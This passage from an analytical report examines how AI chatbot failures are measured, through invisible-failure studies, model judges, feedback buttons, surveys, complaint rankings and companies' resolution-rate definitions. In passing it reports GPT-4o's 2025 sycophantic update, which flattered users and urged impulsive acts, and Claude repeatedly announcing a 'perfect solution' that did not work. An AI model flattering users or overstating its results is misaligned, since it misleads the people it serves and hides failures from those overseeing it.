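| Visible | 12% | 7,500 |
| Invisible | 79% | 49,400 |
| Mixed | 9% | 5,600 |

A mixed conversation contains both kinds. For example, a programmer might complain about a crash but miss a second bug in the same program.

The 63% includes any conversation with a sign of failure anywhere in it, even if the user got something useful in the end, so it isn't a task failure rate. The March version instead used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to tag conversations in which the assistant failed to do what the user had asked. The model tagged 29,640 of 168,563 conversations from the same collection, or 18%.

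The failure rate therefore more than tripled between two versions of one study. The sample also changed, but the change in labels is probably the main reason. In March, the researchers had tuned the tags to leave out doubtful cases. Sonnet rated 84% of conversations good or acceptable overall, but 93% of those rated only acceptable had at least one tag, such as one for an off-topic reply. A broader definition of failure would include many of those conversations.

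The share of failures that users did not signal rose only from 78% to 79% between versions. That makes this result seem more reliable, but both versions use a collection in which most conversations are very short.

### One message or several

In the March sample, 63.5% of conversations had one user message and one reply. The user didn't write again to complain, so a failure in such a conversation is almost certain to be invisible.

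This explains most of the difference between 79% and 50%. If every failure in a single-turn conversation is invisible, and half of the failing longer conversations have only invisible failures, then single-turn conversations must make up about 58% of the failures to give an overall share of 79%:

0.58 × 100% + 0.42 × 50% = 79%

A collection with fewer single-question conversations would have a lower share of invisible failures even if its users noticed and reported errors just as often. The 50% figure for longer conversations is therefore the better guide to multi-step tasks, although a two-turn conversation may just be two unrelated questions. A company that looked only for complaints and corrections would still miss half of the longer conversations that went wrong.

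Potts and Sudhof responded to this point in March, when their figure for the invisible share in longer conversations was 54.7%. They said this was still a majority, and that single questions matter because people ask so many of them. The May figure is no longer a clear majority, but single questions still matter for measuring how often chatbots mislead people.

### How a failure goes unnoticed

The researchers sort invisible failures into eight types. Some describe what the assistant does, such as repeating itself or contradicting an earlier answer, and one is a catch-all for failures with no obvious pattern. Three types cover most of what matters to someone trying to finish a task.

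Sometimes a user leaves without another message, even though the last reply didn't settle the question. Potts gave an example in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 877 transcript* (2026), a podcast interview. He had asked Claude for a program that could play a skateboarding game on his company's website forever. Claude announced a perfect solution, the program played badly, and Claude apologised and announced another. At one point the program scored 36, compared with Potts's own 42. He eventually gave up, but part of the failure was visible because he had told Claude that the program was worse than he was. If he had closed the chat after the first attempt, none of the failure would have been visible.

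In other cases the assistant answers a slightly different request, and the reply is plausible enough that the user doesn't remark on it. One teacher asked for 75 words of directions for running the first meeting of a group of teachers at their school. ChatGPT went over the word limit and gave generic advice about welcoming people and starting with an icebreaker. It didn't ask which subject or age group the teachers taught. Claude Opus 4.6, reviewing the conversation for the March version, counted this as a failure to ask for missing details, but the teacher may have been happy with generic directions.

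In the third pattern, the user accepts a wrong answer because it sounds certain. A user asked which American city had the most gun murders in 2019. ChatGPT named Baltimore, citing the FBI, and then said the city had 348 homicides. The user asked about Chicago, and ChatGPT gave 492. When the user asked again which city had the most homicides, it answered Chicago without mentioning that it had earlier named Baltimore.

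The failure counts as invisible because the user never objected. Yet the question about Chicago suggests that the user had doubts, and the last answer was better than the first. Someone measuring end-to-end success might well have counted the conversation as a success.

Failures were more often visible in software development than in other common subjects. A programmer can run the code and paste in the error message, whereas the user in the Baltimore conversation would have had to look up the crime statistics. Measuring failure by complaints would therefore overstate how often chatbots fail at coding relative to general knowledge.

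### The same kind of request with 2026 models

All of these conversations were with models that are now more than two years old. In March, Potts and Sudhof addressed this by using Claude Opus 4.6 to review 1,038 failures and predict whether a much more capable model would have the same trouble. Opus predicted that the underlying problem would definitely or probably persist in 94% of them. The most common problem, present in 79%, was that the assistant answered when it should have asked a question.

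The researchers acknowledged that this was one model's opinion and suggested testing it on newer conversations. In the May version, they ran their own test by giving 2,000 single-turn requests to models from 2026. The share of replies with a failure fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were invisible.

The 94% prediction now looks far too pessimistic, at least for single questions. The answers got much better, and a user who asks one question cares about the answer. The prediction isn't strictly refuted, because Opus was predicting whether the habit of guessing would persist, and a model can keep guessing but be right much more often.

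The finding that users did not signal most failures adds little, because single-turn requests give them no chance to react. In this test, no user was present to read the new replies.

The test also cannot show how often newer models fail at longer tasks. It leaves out the corrections users make along the way and the problem Laban and colleagues studied, in which a model answers too early and then builds on its mistake.

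Longer conversations are hard to reuse for this purpose. The user's second message in a WildChat conversation responds to what the old model wrote, so it may make no sense if a new model answers the first message differently. Researchers would need either a simulated user, which brings its own problems, or new conversations with real people.

Even for single questions, the drop may not match what users have experienced, because people may make harder requests now than in 2023. WildChat is also public, so the newer models' training data may include some of its conversations.

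### When two judges agree

Potts and Sudhof checked their labels partly by comparing those from different models. Agreement shows that a labelling method gives stable results, but two models can agree and both be wrong. For example, if 300 of 1,000 conversations failed, two models could miss the same 100 failures, wrongly flag the same 50 successes, and label the rest correctly. They would agree on every conversation, but each would mislabel 150. Models trained on similar text are likely to share some errors.

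One of the researchers' examples appears to contain such an error. A user asked whether a newly hired employee in Stockholm would be entitled to parental leave. ChatGPT replied that the employee generally would be, and described Sweden's 480 days of paid leave. Opus marked this as a confident mistake because the reply left out a minimum period of employment. The March version uses the case to illustrate how a confident tone can hide a gap in a model's knowledge.

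But Swedish law doesn't seem to have such a requirement. According to verksamt.se's *Compensation for caring for a sick child (vab)*, official guidance for Swedish businesses, the right to parental leave starts on an employee's first day at work. The English translation of the Government of Sweden's *Parental Leave Act* (1995) contains no minimum period either. ChatGPT was right on this point and the judge was wrong. A second model that made the same mistake would have confirmed the judge's label.

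This one bad example shows why a judge's verdict isn't enough on questions of fact, though it doesn't give an error rate. Opus also confirmed 93% of the March failures it reviewed. Potts and Sudhof took this as a sign that the labels were reliable, though both the labels and the review came from Anthropic's models.

For the March version, each researcher read 100 conversations, and they concluded that Sonnet often caught problems they would have overlooked. However, they read each conversation alongside Sonnet's analysis, which makes it easy to accept a plausible criticism. They would have learned more by labelling the conversations before seeing Sonnet's labels.

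When models disagreed, the researchers had no outside standard to decide between them. In a March comparison on 2,000 conversations, GPT-5.2 put far more failures in the catch-all group than the Claude models did. Potts and Sudhof concluded that GPT-5.2 was worse at the job. They may be right, but the Claude models may instead have found specific faults too readily.

### Leaving can mean satisfaction

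As in the Claude.ai conversations, a user who stops writing may be satisfied or may have given up. Potts and Sudhof try to separate the two by counting a failure only if the user's goal was unresolved, so silence alone shouldn't count. The judge then has to decide from the text whether the last answer was good enough for that user.

It is very hard for models to tell whether a user has walked away. When judges in the May study read the conversations instead of working from tags, they agreed on only 49% of cases. Their kappa was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judges who work from the same tags can agree much more easily, because most of the difficult decisions were already made in the first stage.

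The researchers acknowledge that their ratings reflect the judgement of the models and their own team, not what users thought. They also note that the ratings could miss failures, since a reply that looked acceptable may have caused problems later. Determining whether a reply failed would require evidence from outside the chat, such as whether the teacher used the directions.

### Models grading their own answers

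In the test with 2,000 requests, the judge graded its own answers and those of similar models. A judge that produces a false claim, such as that Swedish employees must wait for parental leave, will also pass that claim when grading its own answer. This would make the newer models' failure rate look too low.

Potts and Sudhof answer this objection well for the old conversations. They argued in March that Sonnet could judge GPT-4 reliably because it was so much more capable. They accepted that this gap wouldn't exist when someone monitors the newest models, and it doesn't exist in the test of 2026 models. Suppose, as an invented example, that the judge caught 90% of the old models' failures and only half of the new ones', and never flagged a good answer. Correcting for judge error would then give true failure rates of about 46% for the old models and just under 20% for the new ones. The improvement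 would still be large, but smaller than in the published figures.

In the TWiT interview, Potts argued that a model can find faults in its own transcripts more accurately than people might expect, because checking an answer is easier than producing one. He said that having models criticise one another had given his team "at least consistent results", but that such checks ultimately need to rest on true verification, which in software can mean running the code. He was much less sure what could provide that verification in legal work.

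The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. Potts, a linguistics professor at Stanford University, founded Bigspin AI, where he and Sudhof both work. Bigspin sells a tool that monitors AI conversations, using specialised models to flag invisible failures. Its customers include organisations whose assistants give medical advice or professional coaching. A finding that most failures escape ordinary monitoring gives such organisations a strong reason to buy the tool. It also suits the company that the paper leads with the overall invisible share instead of the lower share for longer conversations. This interest doesn't make the finding wrong, and others can check it by relabelling the conversations, because Potts and Sudhof have published their code and data.

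### Experienced and inexperienced users

In April 2026, Potts and Sudhof published a follow-up on *AI fluency*, or skill in working with AI. They used a larger release of WildChat, taking about 1,000 English conversations from each month between May 2023 and July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rated the user's fluency in each conversation as minimal, low, moderate or high.

The main analysis covers 20,969 conversations and excludes two unusual groups that could have distorted the results. In 4,335 of the excluded conversations, people had pasted in versions of a viral prompt for Midjourney, an image generator, and the assistant usually handled it badly. The other 1,654 seem to have come from a program that someone had connected to a gaming chat group, so the "user" was often several people at once.

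Of these, 6,917 (33%) had a failure, about half the rate in the main study, which used the same labelling method. Part of the difference may be because the main study's conversations come from a period when the Midjourney prompt was popular. The follow-up also includes newer models.

The most fluent users encountered a failure in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent. But the most fluent users also reacted to many more of the failures. Multiplying the failure rates by the published shares of each type gives the following numbers.

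| In every 100 conversations | Least fluent | Most fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Only invisible failures | 21 | 14 |
| Only visible failures | 3 | 38 |
| Both kinds | under 1 | 12 |
| No failure | 76 | 36 |

Potts and Sudhof emphasise that invisible failures make up 85.6% of failing conversations for the least fluent users and 22.1% for the most fluent. Most of that difference comes from the most fluent users having more visible failures. When conversations with both visible and invisible failures are included, about 26% of all conversations by the most fluent users contain a failure the user didn't react to, compared with about 21% for the least fluent. Fluent users object far more often, but they still seem to miss many failures.

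More fluent users meet more failures partly because they attempt harder tasks. Their tasks averaged 3.1 for complexity on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent users. In a regression that held complexity, conversation length and subject constant, each step up the four-level fluency scale raised the odds of a conversation without any failure by about 12% and doubled the odds that a failure was visible.

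The problem with these results is that the fluency rating and the failure label come from the same transcript. Sonnet counts refining a request over several messages as a sign of fluency and accepting answers passively as a sign of its absence. A user who corrects a mistake therefore looks fluent and also makes the failure visible, so fluency and visible failure are linked almost by definition.

Failures can also affect the fluency rating. Even a skilled user who gets a perfect answer to the first question has nothing to refine and may be rated minimally fluent, but the same user would look fluent if the assistant kept getting things wrong. Rating users' skill in one set of their conversations and counting failures in another would avoid this problem, but it is difficult because WildChat's users are anonymous.

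Potts told TWiT that pushing back lets people solve harder tasks more reliably, and described this as a causal claim. The data are consistent with that claim but can't establish it. They also don't show how often corrections worked, because the regression counts any conversation containing a failure as unsuccessful, even if a programmer spots a bug and gets it fixed.

That definition may explain why the results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users. Anthropic's judge assessed whether Claude completed the task, so a conversation with a corrected mistake could still count as a success. Anthropic also measured experience by sign-up date, which doesn't depend on how the conversation went.

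Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, a separate analysis of almost 10,000 Claude conversations, suggests why errors in finished-looking work are easy to miss. According to The Decoder, when Claude produced something like a document or a small app, the share of users who checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower, and the share who questioned its reasoning was 3.1 points lower. Some users may have tested the app or checked the document after leaving the chat, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

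## What feedback buttons, surveys and public complaints show

Feedback buttons, surveys and public complaints let users say whether they got what they wanted, which a model judge has to guess from a transcript. These reports reveal problems that tests miss, but people don't notice or report every failure, so an assistant that fails twice as often as its rival can get fewer complaints.

### From failure to complaint

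Four things have to happen before a failure appears in a company's complaint figures. The assistant fails the task, the user notices, the user reports it, and the company counts the report. Some complaints are also false alarms, for example when an airline's assistant correctly refuses a refund and the traveller complains anyway. The expected number of complaints per task is:

F × N × R × C + (1 − F) × A

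F is the failure rate, N is the share of failures that users notice, R is the share of noticed failures that they report, and C is the share of those reports that the company counts. A is the share of successful tasks that lead to a counted complaint.

The table compares two invented assistants with no false alarms.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that fail | 10% | 20% |
| Failures that users notice | 60% | 24% |
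| Noticed failures that users report | 50% | 50% |
| Reports that the company counts | 100% | 100% |
| Complaints per 100 tasks | 3 | 2.4 |

Suppose assistant A fails at 10% of its tasks and assistant B fails at 20%, but users report 30% of A's failures and only 12% of B's. A then gets 3 reports per 100 tasks and B gets 2.4, so B looks better although it fails twice as often. This could easily happen if A writes programs and B explains tax rules, because users notice coding mistakes more easily. If users also reported 1% of successful tasks as failures, the totals would be 3.9 and 3.2 reports per 100 tasks, and B would still look better.

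Dividing the complaint rate by the share of failures that users report gives the failure rate, but that share is usually a guess. If it could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, B's 2.4 complaints per 100 tasks would fit any failure rate from 4.8% to 48%.

Trends in complaint rates have the same problem. Suppose B's developer cuts the failure rate from 20% to 15% and also makes the complaint form easier to find, so that users report 24% of failures instead of 12%. Complaints rise from 2.4 to 3.6 per 100 tasks even though the assistant fails less often.

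In Qualtrics' *2026 Consumer Experience Trends Report*, 29% of consumers said they had sent feedback directly to the company after a bad experience, 7.5 points fewer than in 2021. If people had the same number of bad experiences in both years, this change in reporting habits alone would cut direct complaints by about a fifth. In the same report, 42% told friends or family, 15% posted on social media and 30% told nobody. These figures cover all kinds of companies, not only AI services, and include only people who noticed a problem. In the WildChat study, users showed no sign of noticing most failures.

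### Feedback buttons and the GPT-4o rollback

Most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, but people rarely press them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers at Google who used the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

Ratings this sparse barely narrow down the overall failure rate. Suppose users rate 60 of 10,000 replies and give 24 of them a thumbs-down. Even if every rating is correct, the share of bad replies could be anywhere from 0.24% (if all the unrated replies were good) to 99.64% (if they were all bad). A company that reports a 40% failure rate from these ratings assumes that people rate good and bad replies equally often.

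Users can also approve of a reply that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

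The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this kind of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed.

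Feedback also helped the update pass its checks before launch. OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users, and gave the new model to a small number of people. The results of this test and most of the automatic tests looked good. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It trusted the users' positive response and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

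OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs ratings, users' preferences between two replies, and how much people use the model. A model that had learned to earn approval would do well on these. Comparing similar groups of users controls for differences between users, but it can't correct for failures that they enjoy. In the formula, the update may have raised F while lowering N.

User feedback was more useful after the launch. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and monitored usage, user feedback and other signals over the next two days. By Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

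OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the problem, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which a thumbs-up during a chat comes too early to measure.

### Feedback inferred from the next message

Since so few people press the buttons, some researchers look for feedback in what users write next, such as a developer's complaint that "this doesn't work." Nam and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to label the tone of every message after the first in each conversation. The model initially labeled pasted error messages as angry, so the researchers added a step to remove them and judge only the developer's own words.

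About 7% of all turns had a negative tone and 1% a positive one. Tone gave the researchers about thirteen times as many signals as the buttons did, but it still left out the third of conversations in which the developer sent only one message and so never reacted to the reply.

To check the labels, two of the researchers read random samples of messages from each category. Their final judgement matched the model's label for 75% of the messages overall and 85% of those labelled negative. A developer or researcher who wants examples of frustrated users can therefore trust most of what the model flags. But their judgement matched only 75% of the neutral labels, and three-quarters of all turns were labelled neutral. If the other 25% of neutral-labelled turns expressed approval or frustration, the model missed such feelings in about 19% of all turns, more than twice as many as it found.

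The sample also excluded developers who had made ten or fewer requests. This removed people who were only testing the assistant, but probably also some who had tried it, disliked it and given up. Among the remaining developers, those whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, and other things could explain it.

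Reading the tone of a message correctly is also easier than knowing how its writer felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether various methods could identify the user messages that came straight after a dissatisfying ChatGPT reply. It used 107 English conversations in which the users themselves had marked those replies, and 17.8% of the 824 user messages came straight after one.

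They scored each method by its average precision, which is the share of flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying reply, averaged as the method flagged more and more messages. Flagging messages at random would score 17.8%, and a perfect method would score 100%. The best methods scored about 33%. GPT-5.1, which got instructions and at most two examples instead of training on the data, never scored above about 26%.

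One small language model scored 33.1% when given only the user's message and 32.0% when given only the preceding ChatGPT reply, so the user's reaction was barely more informative to that model than the reply itself.

Some of the messages show why the task is hard. One user asked for an Instagram profile for a shop that sells Apple Watches, then answered ChatGPT's suggestion with only "SHORTER". That could be a complaint or just the next instruction, but the user had marked the suggestion as dissatisfying. In another conversation, a programmer followed an explanation of a search function with the name of a different function. When GPT-5.1 was also given ChatGPT's reply, it treated the change of subject as a sign of dissatisfaction, but the user hadn't marked that reply as dissatisfying.

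The Google study's 85% and this study's 33% aren't directly comparable, because the studies use different measures and define the correct label differently. Nam and colleagues asked whether a reader would find the message negative, while Saito and colleagues asked whether the user had been dissatisfied, which the message may not show because a dissatisfied user may simply type the next request. The 33% is a rough figure because it comes from only 107 conversations. It may also be slightly too high for the trained models, because messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and the test data.

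Even a perfect detector of dissatisfaction wouldn't measure failure. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer can be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that contains a subtle error.

### Surveys

Surveys reach people who never press a feedback button, and a well-chosen sample can represent a whole population. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) is based on a survey of more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries, chosen to reflect each country's mix of ages, genders and incomes. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said they had received no benefits from it. Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring and improving customer service, called this a "failure rate" almost four times that of AI use in general.

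The published survey answers include that the AI was easy to use or convenient, saved time, provided useful ideas or information, and brought no benefits. These answers don't show whether people's tasks had failed. A traveller whose refund never arrived might still say that the assistant was easy to use. Another might get the refund after an hour of repeating the booking number, and see no benefit compared with a phone call.

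The survey also counts people instead of tasks, so the same answers are compatible with different failure rates per task. If everyone had used AI customer service exactly once and reported no benefit whenever it failed, the failure rate would be just under 20%. If everyone had used it three times and reported no benefit only when all three attempts failed, the rate would be about 57%, assuming the attempts were independent (0.57³ is about 0.19).

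Survey results can give a different impression when the question changes. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, and 50% said their interactions were easier when companies used generative AI. The same service could help half of its customers and fail a fifth of them, so headlines about it could differ depending on which figure they report.

In a later release from the same survey, Gartner (2026) reported that 7% of respondents had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their most recent contact with customer service. Asking about the most recent contact is a good way to estimate a failure rate, because people can't choose to describe the experience they remember best. But 7% of this sample is only about 250 people. If they were asked whether the chatbot had solved their problem, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either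 way.

Gartner also found that only 27% of customers would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Suppose 1,000 people try a new assistant and 300 have a bad first experience. If 27% of those 300 come back, along with all of the other 700, 781 users remain, including 81 who had a bad start. In a survey of these users, about 10% would report a bad first experience, compared with 30% of everyone who tried the assistant. People don't always do what they say they will in surveys, so the real effect may be smaller, but any survey limited to current users will miss some of the worst experiences.

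Changes in a survey's wording can also look like changes in the technology. *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), from the programming website Stack Overflow, reports that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, compared with 31% the year before. The 2026 question offered several statements to choose from, apparently in place of a simpler scale of trust and distrust. The 87% consists of 48% who trust AI when they can easily verify the output, 16% who trust it only for low-risk work, and 23% who trust it for many tasks, whether or not those include important decisions. If only the last group is counted as trusting AI, trust fell from the year before.

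Our World in Data warns that respondents to Stack Overflow's developer survey aren't a random sample, since people who visit the site often are more likely to see the survey. In the 2025 survey, 66% of developers complained of AI answers that were "almost right, but not quite", according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. This figure counts developers, so it doesn't show what share of answers had this problem.

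### Rankings of public complaints

In September 2026, Go Humanize AI published a ranking of the "most frustrating" AI tools, with ChatGPT first. According to *New study reveals the most frustrating AI tools to use* (Gibson, 2026), Go Humanize AI counted each of 20 tools' mentions on Reddit that contained "error", "not working", "broken", "annoying", "slow" or "frustrating", then added the six totals. ChatGPT's total was about 42 million, compared with about 22 million for Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters.

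The ranking does not adjust for how many people use each chatbot. According to the study, it measures discussion instead of quality, and widely used tools may appear more often. A rough adjustment is possible using Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), which asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 which chatbots they ever use. The table shows each chatbot's Reddit mentions divided by the percentage of adults who use it.

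| Tool | Reddit mentions | US adults who use it | Mentions per percentage point of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 42.1 million | 44% | 0.96 million |
| Character.AI | 22.4 million | 3% | 7.5 million |
| Claude | 9.8 million | 6% | 1.6 million |
| Gemini | 5.3 million | 24% | 0.22 million |
| Grok | 0.80 million | 8% | 0.10 million |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.48 million | 17% | 0.03 million |

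ChatGPT falls from first to third of these six tools, behind Character.AI and Claude. This ranking isn't accurate either, because Reddit has users all over the world, including teenagers, whereas Pew Research Center surveyed only American adults. Someone who opens Copilot once a month also counts the same as someone who uses Claude all day. It would be better to divide by the number of tasks that Reddit users gave each tool, but probably nobody outside the companies knows that number.

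The numerator is just as doubtful, because a mention isn't necessarily a complaint. "Claude found the error in my code" contains one of the six words, and so does a question about using ChatGPT to fix a slow laptop. Adding the totals also counts a post twice if it describes a tool as both slow and broken. Some names can match unrelated posts, because "notion" is an ordinary word and Gemini is a star sign.

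The totals look odd. Gibson lists 9.28 million mentions of "annoying" for Character.AI and only 688,000 for ChatGPT, which has far more users. The search may have picked up people discussing annoying characters in films and games. Nearly all the published totals are rounded to three significant digits, which suggests that they are search engine estimates rather than counts of posts.

Incident databases have stricter standards for what they include. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects reports, mostly from the news, of harm or near-harm from AI systems. Editors review each submission and group reports of the same event, so ten articles about one failure count as one incident. This removes much of the double counting and most false alarms.

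Before a chatbot failure appears in a public incident database, someone has to notice it, a journalist usually has to write about it, someone has to submit the article, and an editor has to accept it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. That case became news because the customer took the airline to a tribunal. A traveller who gets the same wrong answer and pays the full fare will probably never appear in a database. These databases also don't record how many tasks AI systems complete without incident, so a rise in incidents could come from more failures, more use or more press attention.

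### What complaints are good for

A single well-documented complaint can prove that a kind of failure is possible, which an average cannot do, and can show how serious the consequences were. The Air Canada case did both, and an engineer could learn from it without knowing how often such failures happen.

Complaints can also reveal failures that developers didn't test for. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before April 2025 but had no launch test for it. After the rollback, it began adding one and planned to let volunteers try some future models early and give direct feedback. Any airline could similarly turn each confirmed complaint into a test that its assistant has to pass before the next update.

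*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes an attempt to automate part of this work at Amazon. The system looks for signs of dissatisfaction, such as corrections and rewordings, then works backwards through the agent's steps to find the cause, which might be an outdated help page or a badly described tool. It identified the step responsible in 72.7% of 60 artificial conversations with known faults, and 82% of its repairs worked. Live conversations would be harder, partly because their faults aren't known in advance. This use of feedback doesn't require a representative sample, because a help page with the wrong refund deadline needs correcting even if only one customer complains.

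Feedback is also useful for detecting sudden changes. Suppose an airline's assistant handles 10,000 tasks a day and normally gets about 300 complaints. Chance alone would make the daily count vary by about 17 (one standard deviation), so a jump to 400 the day after an update almost certainly means something has changed. People's willingness to complain rarely shifts overnight, so the update is the most likely cause, unless the company has just moved the complaint button or the assistant has been in the news.

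A slow change in complaints is much harder to interpret. Over a year, some users leave, others learn to avoid certain tasks, and the assistant's mistakes may become harder to notice. Complaints could fall by half with no change in the failure rate. Products are also hard to compare because their users, tasks and complaint forms differ.

### How to get a failure rate from users

The most useful change would be to choose which customers to ask instead of waiting for complaints. Suppose the airline picks 2,000 tasks at random, including abandoned ones. A week later, when any refund should have arrived, it asks each customer whether they got what they came for. In this invented example, 800 reply, and 120 of them (15%) say no.

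The 15% could still be wrong for two reasons. Some of the 800 may be mistaken, and the 1,200 who didn't reply may have had different experiences. To check the replies, the airline compares a random subsample with its booking and payment records. It finds that 90% of the customers who said no really had a failed task, but so did 10% of those who said yes, perhaps because they hadn't noticed that the refund was too small. The failure rate among people who replied is then:

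0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 22%

The airline also picks 150 of the 1,200 silent customers at random, phones them until it reaches them, and checks their records too. It finds that 30% of their tasks failed. Since 40% of the original sample replied and 60% didn't, the overall failure rate is:

0.4 × 22% + 0.6 × 30% ≈ 27%

If the airline checked 200 of the "yes" replies and 100 of the "no" replies, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. The original answers suggested a failure rate of 15%, which is well outside that range.

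Checking the records of 450 random tasks, without asking any customers, would have been about as precise. But the records show only what the assistant did, so the airline needs customers to explain what they wanted. If a customer asked for a refund and accepted a voucher because the assistant wrongly said refunds were impossible, the records would show a correctly issued voucher.

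## Resolution rates reported by companies that deploy assistants

Companies that deploy assistants mostly rely on figures their systems already produce, because following up a random sample of customers is slow. The most common figure is the *resolution rate*, the share of customer contacts that a company counts as settled by its assistant. Companies often count a contact as settled if no human took over, so a company can report a resolution rate of 70% when its assistant has solved only half of its customers' problems.

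### What companies count as success

Assistants from the vendor EBI.AI have an average success rate of 96%, according to *What is task success rate and how is it starting to evolve* (Henderson, 2024). A success means the assistant understood the request and answered it without help from staff. The definition doesn't mention accuracy, so giving a traveller a confident wrong answer about a refund could count as a success.

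An accurate answer can also leave the work undone. Salesforce's *Your AI Agent Works, But Do Your Users Think It's Worth It?* gives the example of an employee who asks for the company's travel expense rules. The agent can't open the policy document, so it tells the employee where to find it. Salesforce calls this reply technically successful, but the employee still has to look up the answer.

Aident AI, which sells software that connects agents to other programs, counts tool calls instead of conversations. A tool call is a single action, such as updating a product in an online shop. Aident AI's *What 4,187 Production AI Agent Tool Calls Reveal* covers 13 days in August 2026, when 3,277 of 4,187 calls (78.3%) ended successfully. The company warns that this rate doesn't show whether the agent chose the right action or finished the user's task. In 29 of the 910 failures, the software stopped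 until someone accepted a risk, which may have been desirable.

A company's reported handoff rate also depends on what it counts. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a randomised test of a new version of a conversational assistant. The share of replies that routed a user to a human on request nearly halved, from 5.60% to 3.08%, and the share that offered a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. But the rate of actual handoffs fell only slightly, from 8.56% to 8.20%.

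### How Fin treats a customer who stops replying

Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by Fin, its customer-service agent, so its rules for counting resolutions are unusually detailed. It counts a resolution as confirmed when the customer writes something like "that helped", and as assumed when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. If the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours of an answer, that also counts as an assumed resolution.

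If a customer is frustrated by Fin's answer and leaves, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, and it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. In its published rule, Intercom doesn't mention customers who phone instead, so their conversations presumably still count as resolved.

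If a customer doesn't respond to a clarifying question, Intercom counts the conversation as abandoned and charges nothing. This is sensible, but it means that when a customer goes silent, Intercom can earn money only if the assistant's last message was an answer. In the Lost in Conversation experiment, answering too early was one of the main ways models failed.

A conversation can count as resolved even if the customer asked for a human. According to Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, this happens if the company has set Fin to collect information before a handoff and the customer stops replying without providing it.

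Intercom customer bosbeest (2025) checked Fin's results by hand. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on the company's forum, reports that Fin handled 40 tickets in four weeks and marked 16 as resolved, a rate of 40%. The customer found that nine of the 16 weren't solved, which lowers the rate to 7 of 40, or 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, apparently a slip). Sixteen tickets from one dissatisfied business can't show how often Fin's label is wrong in general, but any business could repeat the check in an afternoon.

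### From 70% resolved to 50% successful

Suppose 1,000 customers each contact an assistant about one problem, and 700 never reach a human. If the company counts those 700 as resolved, its resolution rate is 70%, even if 120 of them return with the same problem within a week and another 80 give up.

| What happened | Customers |
|---|---|
| Passed to a human | 300 |
| Closed by the assistant, then returned | 120 |
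| Closed by the assistant, then gave up | 80 |
| Closed by the assistant and solved | 500 |

The assistant's end-to-end success rate is 50%, assuming the remaining 500 customers got what they wanted. If the company's staff solved all 300 cases passed to them and all 120 that came back, 92% of customers would eventually get what they wanted.

The 120 returns may never be visible in the resolution rate. If the company logs them as new contacts and the assistant closes 84 of them without a human, its rate is 784 out of 1,120, which is still 70%. The technology company T-Tech used a similar rule for one of its systems, described in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026). A session counted as automated if the customer didn't reply before a time limit, and any later message started a new session. The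 researchers checked correctness separately by having operators grade the sessions blind.

T-Tech has also published figures for repeat contact. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned customers with questions about a referral programme to either a new AI agent or the existing scripted bot. The eight-day test covered about 17,500 conversations in each group.

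| | Scripted bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| At least one error, in expert review | 25.9% | 9.3% |

The agent did better in every row, but its lead varied widely. Its lead on repeat contact shrank from 5.2 points after two days to 2.9 after five, so a company that stopped counting after two days would have overestimated the benefit.

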